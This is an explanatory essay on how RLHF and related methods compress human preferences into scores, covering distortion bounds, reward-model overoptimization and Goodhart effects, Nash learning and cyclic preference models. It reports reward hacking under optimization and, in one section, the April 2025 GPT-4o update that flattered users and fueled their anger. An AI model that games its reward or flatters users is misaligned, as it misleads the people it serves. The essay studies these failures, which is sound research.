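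Models that assume more structure need fewer comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models where utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In these models, one comparison per person can't show which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should prefer, but two per person identify the full mix of preferences in the population under mild conditions. Other researchers identify this mix almost completely, under suitable conditions, by having people pick the best of three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument that when groups with different preferences are unlabeled, developers need richer feedback than choices between two answers.

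Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, in its model, combining choices with response times brings distortion down to 1, meaning no loss, as the data grow. With choices alone, some loss can remain however much data there is. The result depends on the assumed link between speed and strength of preference, but people may also choose quickly just because a comparison is easy.

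### Groups that lose from a good average

Distortion compares a method with the best single policy for everybody, so it doesn't measure what is lost by giving everybody the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, illustrate this loss with two equally large camps that each value only their own favorite answer. Any policy that treats both camps the same has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each camp its favorite answer achieves 1.

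Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups that the developer names in advance, such as age groups or coffee experts. A person can belong to several groups, and a separate policy for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million policies. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one policy per group and gives each user a blend of the policies for their groups. Each user's single comparison updates the policies for all their groups.

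With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most the lowest value any method can guarantee for a whole population. The amount of data needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half as large. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

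Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. They then calculated the distortion for six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population:

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
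| GLHF | 1.08 |
| No training, each coffee served equally often | 1.12 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with no training. When the simulated choices included errors, with η at 4, the worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning, both well below the worst-case bound of 2.07 for the whole population at that η.

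This experiment is useful because the researchers could check the policies against people's own ratings, which the methods never used. But it had only four options, the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they did not report a result for RLHF. Treating the ratings as utilities also assumes that one person's rating of 4 means the same as another's.

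### How much do real populations lose?

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the loss in four datasets of human choices. They fitted a utility function to each person's choices and calculated the best possible average gain over picking options at random. They then calculated how much of that gain a system would lose by following a randomly chosen person on each question.

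RLHF produces the same average result in their model if people always choose the option they prefer and each person provides the same share of the labels on every question. The accuracy column shows how well the fitted functions predicted choices that the researchers had set aside:

| Dataset | Prediction accuracy | Average majority margin | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
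| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

We can't tell from these losses how much is due to hidden intensity, because a system that follows a random person loses value even when everyone cares equally. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, all equally strongly (a margin of 0.60). A system that follows a random person picks B 20% of the time and loses 40% of the possible gain. A system that always follows the majority loses nothing, though it knows no more about intensity. The 26% loss for chatbot answers could therefore come entirely from this randomness. A chatbot trained to give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time would avoid most of it.

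Poorly estimated utilities could also make people seem to disagree more than they do. For the trolley problems, the fitted functions predicted new choices with less accurate probabilities than a constant 50% guess, so the 41.8% figure is especially uncertain. The kidney data are the most reliable, with about 480 comparisons per person, and they show the smallest loss.

The worst losses occur only when a large majority with weak preferences opposes a small group with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that this pattern does not generally arise in their four datasets. Together with the coffee results, this suggests that typical losses are well below the factor of 2.5 that the theory permits at η = 5. But the evidence from the four datasets is limited because the researchers inferred how strongly people cared from how consistently they chose.

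## How do errors in a utility function grow when it is optimized?

An error in a reward model's scores does no harm until a policy acts on them. The harm then depends on the optimization strength, β. The formula for the best RLHF policy, which DPO also uses, gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

If the reward model overstates the gap between A and B by 0.5, the odds of A are too high by a factor of e^(0.5β). The factor is about 1.6 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 10.

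A large error in the odds doesn't always lead to a much worse answer, though. If the reward model's error in the reward gap between any two answers is at most 0.5, its highest-scoring answer is at most 0.5 worse than the best one, however large β is. The loss can be large only if the reward model is badly wrong about some answer.

That answer may be too rare to matter during training. Suppose ordinary answers have a true value and a reward of 0, while one answer in 10,000 is harmful, with a true value of −5, but gets a reward of 1. The reward model is off by six points on the harmful answer, yet its average squared error over the starting model's answers is only 0.0036.

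| β | Share of harmful answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.01% | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.03% | −0.001 |
| 5 | 1.5% | −0.07 |
| 10 | 69% | −3.4 |

A low average error in training therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the average gives little weight to rare answers and optimization can make those answers common.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this. In their model, people value each of a finite set of possible world states on a scale from 0 to 1, and an AI system's values may differ from people's in a limited share of those states. If people consider no state perfect, an error in one state is enough to allow a "catastrophic" value function, one for which unlimited optimization always leads to the worst outcome.

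In their example, an AI system controls two railroad switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1. If people considered some states perfect, the system would have to be wrong about more states before a catastrophe was guaranteed. The theorem is about which value functions could pass a test of overall agreement. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce a catastrophic one.

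### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can also optimize without retraining the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward.

Suppose each answer's reward is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true value then rises in proportion to the reward:

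expected true value = reward × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here both reward and true value are measured from their averages. If the variances of true value and error are equal, half of any gain in reward is a gain in true value.

The table shows the average true value of the chosen answer, where a randomly chosen answer averages 0 and true values have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the reward is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining 1 in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets between 100 and 10,000 extra points.

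| Answers sampled | No error | Bell-curve error | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The bell-curve error removes 29% of the possible gain at every sample size, but sampling more answers always helps. With the bug, sampling more answers helps at first because most small samples contain no answer that triggers it. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten such answers, and the one with the most extra points is selected, even though its true value is no better than that of an answer picked at random.

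Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does, then as the required reward rises, the average true value of the answers that qualify falls back to the average for all answers. If errors are independent and have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of qualifying answers instead rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

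RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model, measured as the average of log(π/π₀), but this penalty doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose one answer in a billion has a reward of one million. Raising its probability to one in 10,000 adds 100 to the average reward, but the drift is only about 0.001, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The average reward is much higher, yet 9,999 answers in 10,000 are only as good as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed rewards always allow policies like this, though they note that training may not find them.

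The researchers also checked the tails of two open reward models. One scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of text were also mostly consistent with light tails. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If a model wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and it would drift by about 13, as much as from picking the best of more than a million answers. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a bug like the one in the table could still exist.

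Even light-tailed errors can stop optimization from raising true value if their size depends on the true value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors on ordinary ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. If the errors vary more than the true values do, nearly all the answers with very high rewards are overrated ordinary ones. The average true value then never rises much above 1, however hard we optimize.

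### Leaving out something people care about

Optimization can make things worse than no optimization when improving one quality uses up another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people want more of and a limit on how much of them can exist at once. An AI system maximizes a utility function that includes only some of these attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system could trade any amount above that for more of an included one.

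Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system maximizes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

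| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total the system maximizes | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. Stopping partway would give the best possible outcome, but the system continues because the total it maximizes is still rising, and the site ends up worse than it began.

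The final loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and limits on the other attributes keep them from making up for it.

A reward model that reads the whole answer doesn't literally omit any attribute. Cross and colleagues discuss a similar objection by Neth, who argued that a simplified utility function could respond to every attribute and still differ from people's values. They give a condition under which such a function can still be catastrophic. Reward models can also come close to omitting an attribute in practice. The linear model fitted to accuracy and warmth gave accuracy no weight, although two-thirds of people judged answers by accuracy alone.

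### What happens in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization helps before it starts to hurt. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, preferring the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

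Proxy scores kept rising, but gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the drift, these curves fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/2b. It falls back to its starting level at d = a/b, where the drift is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

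Larger proxies had a smaller b, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More training labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at about the same drift. Penalizing drift worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

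More selection always helps when errors are independent and follow a bell curve, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the errors depend on true value, since the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails.

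Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their own paper asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a drift of at most K, no method can raise the average true value by more than roughly

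σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

This leaves out a term for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The formula implies that developers should allow drift to grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Drift beyond that can't produce further gains and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Either way, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M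 by only 40%.

In some tasks, researchers can check the answers without a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a language model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after it was trained on legal reasoning. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

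Some researchers try to prevent overoptimization by changing the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to superficial features such as length and phrasing, which a policy can easily exploit. They constrain their reward model to base each judgment on a small number of non-negative factors, and report that this substantially reduces overoptimization.

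### Optimizing scores that can't fit the choices

The experiments with gold models measure estimation error. The gold model gives every answer a single score, and its labels follow from those scores, so a utility function fits the labels perfectly. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, generating the noise with the Bradley–Terry model. Neither experiment includes the loss from compressing human choices into one score, because the choices in both came from one score.

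No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of representation error under optimization, but a small calculation can illustrate it. In the earlier example, Marta chooses curry over soup 55% of the time, curry over salad 60% of the time, and soup over salad 95% of the time. If she answers equally many questions about each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.37 for soup, 0 for curry and −1.06 for salad. Now imagine that a policy starts by serving each dish equally often, and a developer optimizes it for these scores. We can judge the policy by how often Marta would choose its dish over curry, which she prefers to each of the other two more often than not. When the policy serves curry, that counts as half a win.

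| β | Policy serves soup | Wins against curry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 52% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 65% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 45.1% |

The win rate rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This calculation, however, uses Marta's exact choice rates, so it has no estimation error, and more data of the same kind would not move the peak. Weak optimization helps because it mostly replaces salad, but strong optimization replaces curry with soup and cancels the gain.

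The effect is small, though, and it depends on the comparison. Soup has a higher Borda score than curry, so strong optimization succeeds by that measure. When choices fit no utility function, there is no true score to plot against drift, which may be one reason researchers haven't run the experiment. They could instead generate labels from known choice rates that no utility function fits, optimize a policy, and report how often its answers win against several fixed alternatives. Repeating this with more labels each time would show how much of the decline remains.

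### The sycophantic version of ChatGPT

The labels people give may also not match what they actually want, a problem that Gao and colleagues acknowledge their experiments leave out. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers in their ratings, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

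OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." It completed the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

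In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the recommendation website, because immediate approval was easy to measure but didn't capture everything OpenAI wanted for its users. A reward model could have predicted every thumbs-up correctly and still have encouraged flattery, because the error was in treating approval as a measure of how good an answer was.

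The case is weaker evidence about how much each change contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier research. Studies had found that some sycophantic behavior can increase after RLHF, but it was often unclear whether the cause was the learned reward, the optimization method or both.

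### When is optimization weak enough?

A simple formula describes what happens as β increases. For a policy that multiplies probabilities by e^(β × reward),

rate of change of average true value = covariance of reward and true value

where the covariance is over the answers the policy currently gives. It is positive if higher-reward answers tend to be better. A little optimization therefore helps whenever reward and true value go together across the starting model's answers, even if the reward model ranks many pairs wrongly. As β grows, the policy gives different answers, and the relationship can weaken or reverse. The average true value peaks when the covariance reaches zero. In Marta's case, this happens at a β of about 2, when salad has nearly disappeared and the remaining choice is mostly between soup and curry.

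Keeping drift small limits the possible loss if true values follow a bell curve. Aouad and colleagues' limit on gains, σ√(2K), also applies to losses, since the same proof works with the signs reversed. With a drift of 0.02, the average true value can't rise or fall by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, so a developer who wants a large improvement has to accept the risk of a larger loss.

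This guarantee fails if a few answers are disastrous, because a tiny drift can make a very rare answer much more common. A limit on how much any answer's probability can increase is then more useful. Best-of-16 sampling makes an answer at most 16 times as likely, so the harmful answer that started at one in 10,000 would appear at most once in 625 answers. Setting β to 10 made the same answer nearly 7,000 times as likely.

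Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top-scoring share of options, such as the top 10%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With a 10% cutoff, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For robots that plan by searching for high-reward actions, *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) derives a limit on how strongly the planner should favor high rewards and a threshold for not searching at all.

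Developers also need to know what their drift figures measure. At an early checkpoint, the legal model's logged drift was 0.007, but its accuracy on 84 test questions had fallen from 50% to 33% over the previous 30 training steps. If 0.007 were the drift for whole answers, accuracy could differ from the starting model's by at most about six percentage points. The software was probably reporting the average drift per token (a word or part of one), which would add up to much more over a long answer.

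## Can alignment methods keep more of what people's choices say?

Weak optimization limits the harm a bad score can do, but it can't restore the information the score left out. Developers have to replace the single score to keep more of that information.

### Training a policy that no other policy beats

Suppose again that people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. If a policy always gives the same answer, people will choose some other answer over it more than half the time. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then look for a policy that mixes answers so that it wins at least half the time against every other policy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

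For three answers, we can find this policy by hand. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. Against an opponent that always gives A, the policy breaks even if

0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.5

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this means that b = c. Against an opponent that always gives B, it breaks even if

0.6a + 0.5b + 0.1c = 0.5

which means that a = 4c. The policy therefore gives A two-thirds of the time and B and C one-sixth each. It also breaks even against C, and so against any mixture of the three.

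An ordinary reward model ranks B first if the developer draws the three answers equally often, and a policy that always gives B loses to A 60% of the time. The Nash policy doesn't depend on how often the developer draws each answer, provided the preference model is accurate for every pair. Oddly, B's 90% win rate against C mainly helps A, because C is the only answer that beats A. If that rate fell to 60%, the Nash policy would give each answer a third of the time.

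Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that when one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always gives that answer. Marta chooses curry over soup 55% of the time and over salad 60% of the time, so she would always get curry, whereas the best-fitting scores put soup first. But the size of the majority has no effect. If she chose curry over soup only 49% of the time, the policy would switch entirely to soup.

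Munos and colleagues argue that their solution, the Nash policy, is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, another prefers X to Z, a third prefers Z to Y, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A fully optimized RLHF policy gives only X when the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, but only Y when they make up 34%, 33% and 33%. The Nash policy barely changes, from 34% X, 34% Y and 32% Z to 33% X, 33% Y and 34% Z. The argument works when preferences form a circle like this one, but Marta's case shows that a Nash policy can also switch abruptly unless a penalty on drift smooths the change.

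It is uncertain how often circles arise among chatbot answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a majority circle approaches one exponentially as the number of answers grows. But a circle among thousands of answers does little harm if one good answer beats all the others.

Training can also cycle, so that a policy that mostly gives A learns to give C, then B, then A again. Munos and colleagues prevent this by having the policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model, and they prove that the exact version of their algorithm converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found a possible stability problem in simple self-play and added a stabilizing step.

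Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their method on text summaries, using a large language model as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF policy, plain self-play won 48.9%, and a version trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8%, so the choice of training opponent made a large difference. The researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either their approach or RLHF is superior, partly because the two relied on different learned models. The best version also beat all 13 other policies they tested, so the top policies on this task didn't beat one another in a circle.

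### Giving each answer a vector

A preference model that reads answers in pairs needs 4,950 readings to compare 100 answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, need only 100, because their general preference model reads each answer once and gives it a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds of A over B = (x of A) × (y of B) − (y of A) × (x of B)

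Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with x as the score. But if A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87, so the model predicts a cycle with a 70% majority at each step. If the vectors have more coordinates, the model adds up several of these products, and with enough coordinates it can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

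Zhang and colleagues used a dataset of rated answers to construct circles of preferences, in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Their model predicted every choice correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry could not have done much better, because no ranking can match more than two of the three choices in a circle. The test shows that the model can represent circular preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

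Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that these vectors can struggle with an ordinary situation, in which one answer beats everything in a circle. With two numbers per answer, this is impossible. Each answer beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, and the answers in a circle of wins go all the way around. Longer vectors can represent some cases, but no fixed length covers all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

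log-odds of A over B = score of A − score of B + cyclic part

A high enough score lets one answer beat the rest, while the cyclic part handles the circle among them.

In the table, RewardBench 2 measures how often a model picks the right answers from a set. Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge prefers the trained policy's answers to a reference model's.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Score plus cyclic part |
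|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, 2-billion-parameter model | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8-billion-parameter model | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Arena-Hard, trained with the smaller model | 40.9% | 42.1% | 46.8% |

The last figure also reflects a second change: Huang and colleagues used a new training schedule that emphasizes the score at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part.

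### Do the gains come from keeping cycles?

The RewardBench 2 gains probably don't show that alignment methods can keep more of what people's choices say. The benchmark's makers decided which answers are right, so a utility function that gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would score perfectly. The gains are also about as large as the effect of minor design choices. In one version of the larger model, removing a limit on the length of the vectors raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%. Huang and colleagues also found that the vectors did not average to zero, although their theory requires this, so the "cyclic" part may contain some ordinary ranking information.

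Win rates can also rise because answers get longer. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms and two sizes of preference model, and compared each policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After the last round of training, policies trained with their general preference model had higher raw win rates than those trained with a Bradley–Terry model in all four cases, but lower win rates after an adjustment for answer length. In one case, switching from Bradley–Terry to the general model raised the raw rate from 38.6% to 41.5% but lowered the adjusted rate from 40.4% to 39.0%, while the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens.

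*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain, with a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for similar training with a Bradley–Terry reward. Its method treats each pair of numbers in the vector as a separate quality, puts all the qualities on the same scale, and adjusts training when one starts to dominate. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm reached only 39.0% with the same kind of preference model, so the training method clearly matters.

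Umer and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Using one pair of numbers instead of three lowered the win rate to 44.2%. Putting all the qualities on one shared scale lowered it by about four points, and removing the correction for a dominant quality lowered it by 3.7. But one pair can represent a circle, as the example above shows, so the benefit of three seems to come from keeping several qualities apart. A set of ordinary scores might do that just as well. A good test would give several Bradley–Terry scores the same scaling and correction.

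The judges also add some uncertainty. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable judgments of long answers, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. If a judge has such preferences, a policy can score better than its rival against GPT-4 Turbo and still lose to that rival directly. Comparing policies head-to-head, as Munos and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

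Some developers remove circles from the data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that corrects comparisons, or gives them less weight, if they create circles that contradict a reward model checked against human judgments. This is sensible if the circles are mistakes, but it would also erase any that reflect people's real preferences.

### Letting the menu matter

None of these methods can represent a decoy, because their prediction for a pair doesn't depend on what else is available. One solution is to let every option on the menu raise or lower the scores of the others. In the 1982 decoy experiment, for example, the decoy would shift one car's score by 0.90 in log-odds. Ten dishes would need ten scores and at most 90 numbers for their effects on each other, far fewer than the 5,110 needed to score each dish separately on every menu. This reduction depends on assuming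 that the effects of different dishes add up.

Other models attribute the menu's influence to the limits of human thinking. In 2016 Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed that people estimate each option's overall value with a lot of error but can easily see which of two options is cheaper or gets better mileage. A car that beats a decoy on both is then more likely to be a good car, so it makes sense for someone who can't calculate values precisely to favor it. A method that assumes this theory can infer people's values from their choices while treating the decoy's effect as a result of limited calculation. In 2024 Sebastiaan De Peuter and colleagues built a practical version and found that it inferred people's utilities better than variants of Bradley–Terry. But this inference, like any attempt to separate goals from errors, depends on the theory being right.

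Chatbot developers often lack the data for such models. Halpern and colleagues note that when people rank several answers at once, developers often convert the ranking into pairs, which discards the record of which answers were shown together.

### Keeping disagreement and intensity

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each answer a range of possible scores. Suppose a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is worth 3 to raters who judge helpfulness and −2 to those who judge harmlessness, while a refusal is worth 0 to both. If the two groups are the same size, the harmful answer has the higher average, 0.5. A developer with the whole range can instead rank answers by a low percentile, which puts the refusal first. The researchers found that ranking this way made a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels less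 vulnerable to jailbreaks. However, two answers with identical ranges might please the same half of the population or opposite halves, and the ranges don't show which.

A small set of reward models can keep that information. Halpern and colleagues' method fits several reward models so that their combined choices match the population's choice rates. For Marta, Ben and Nina, three ordinary utility functions reproduce the pooled circle exactly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' choices, which can form circles when researchers pool answers that follow several consistent rankings. This approach fits the evidence about people better than a cyclic model, because stable circles within one person are rare outside specially designed gambles. A chatbot could then show several answers or use the reward model that best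 matches the user.

Developers can also adapt rewards to each person, for example by using a few of her choices to estimate how much weight she gives each quality in a shared set. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add response times. In their model, a person gathers evidence until it favors one option strongly enough, so stronger preferences produce faster choices:

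strength of preference = average choice / (2 × average time)

Here choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1. Someone who picks A 99% of the time is hard to tell apart from someone who picks it 99.99% of the time. But the second person's preference is twice as strong in log-odds, and in this model she decides about twice as fast.

In a test of the method, 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 earlier choices from people left out of training, a small language model predicted new choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four earlier choices, accuracy was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them.

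Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified language model cannot adapt to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This limit comes from the simplified model, because under their assumptions, fitting a Bradley–Terry model directly to enough of one person's choices would recover her preferences. Response times can also mislead, since people take longer to read long answers.

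Developers could also learn more by asking people to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would in a second group where all six possible rankings were equally common. But if people pick the best of three, nobody in the first group picks B, while a third of the second group does. A developer could therefore tell the groups apart with one question per person, though the question takes longer to answer.

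### What does the extra detail cost?

A flexible model can fit noise as if it were preference. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. If each option gets a single score, the best-fitting scores miss each log-odds by about 0.2. Adding a cyclic part to the model could remove that error, but the model would also fit noise in the sample. With fewer than about 40 comparisons of each pair, estimating the cyclic part adds more error on average than leaving it out. Many pairs of chatbot answers are compared only once. Models can also learn from similar answers, so the threshold isn't always 40, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found inconsistent ratings, which add to the noise.

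Modeling interactions between features also greatly increases the number of weights to learn. If 100 features describe each answer, an ordinary linear score needs 100 weights, while a model that lets every feature interact with every other needs 4,950. Restricting the model to one pair of numbers per answer reduces this to 197. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove upper limits on such models' losses during learning in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. For one simple method, the limit grows with the fourth power of the number of features, although actual losses may be much smaller.

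Developers can check whether they need the extra detail. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) provides a statistical test of whether a single set of scores is enough.

Under a mixed policy, two people who ask the same question can also get different answers, and with the Nash policy for A, B and C they do half the time. That may be welcome for story ideas, but not for questions about medication or benefits. RLHF policies usually vary their answers too, but a developer can make them consistent by always choosing the highest-scoring answer. When majority preferences form a circle, always giving the same answer means overruling a majority that prefers another one.

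Cyclic preferences also make auditing harder. When a reward model ranks answers by score, an auditor can list the highest-ranked answers and look for dangerous ones. A cyclic model may have no highest-ranked answer, and whether it prefers a dangerous answer can depend on which answer it is compared with. Huang and colleagues' separate score helps because the cyclic part of their model can't exceed a fixed size for a given prompt. If a safe answer's score is higher than a dangerous answer's by more than that amount, the model always prefers the safe answer.
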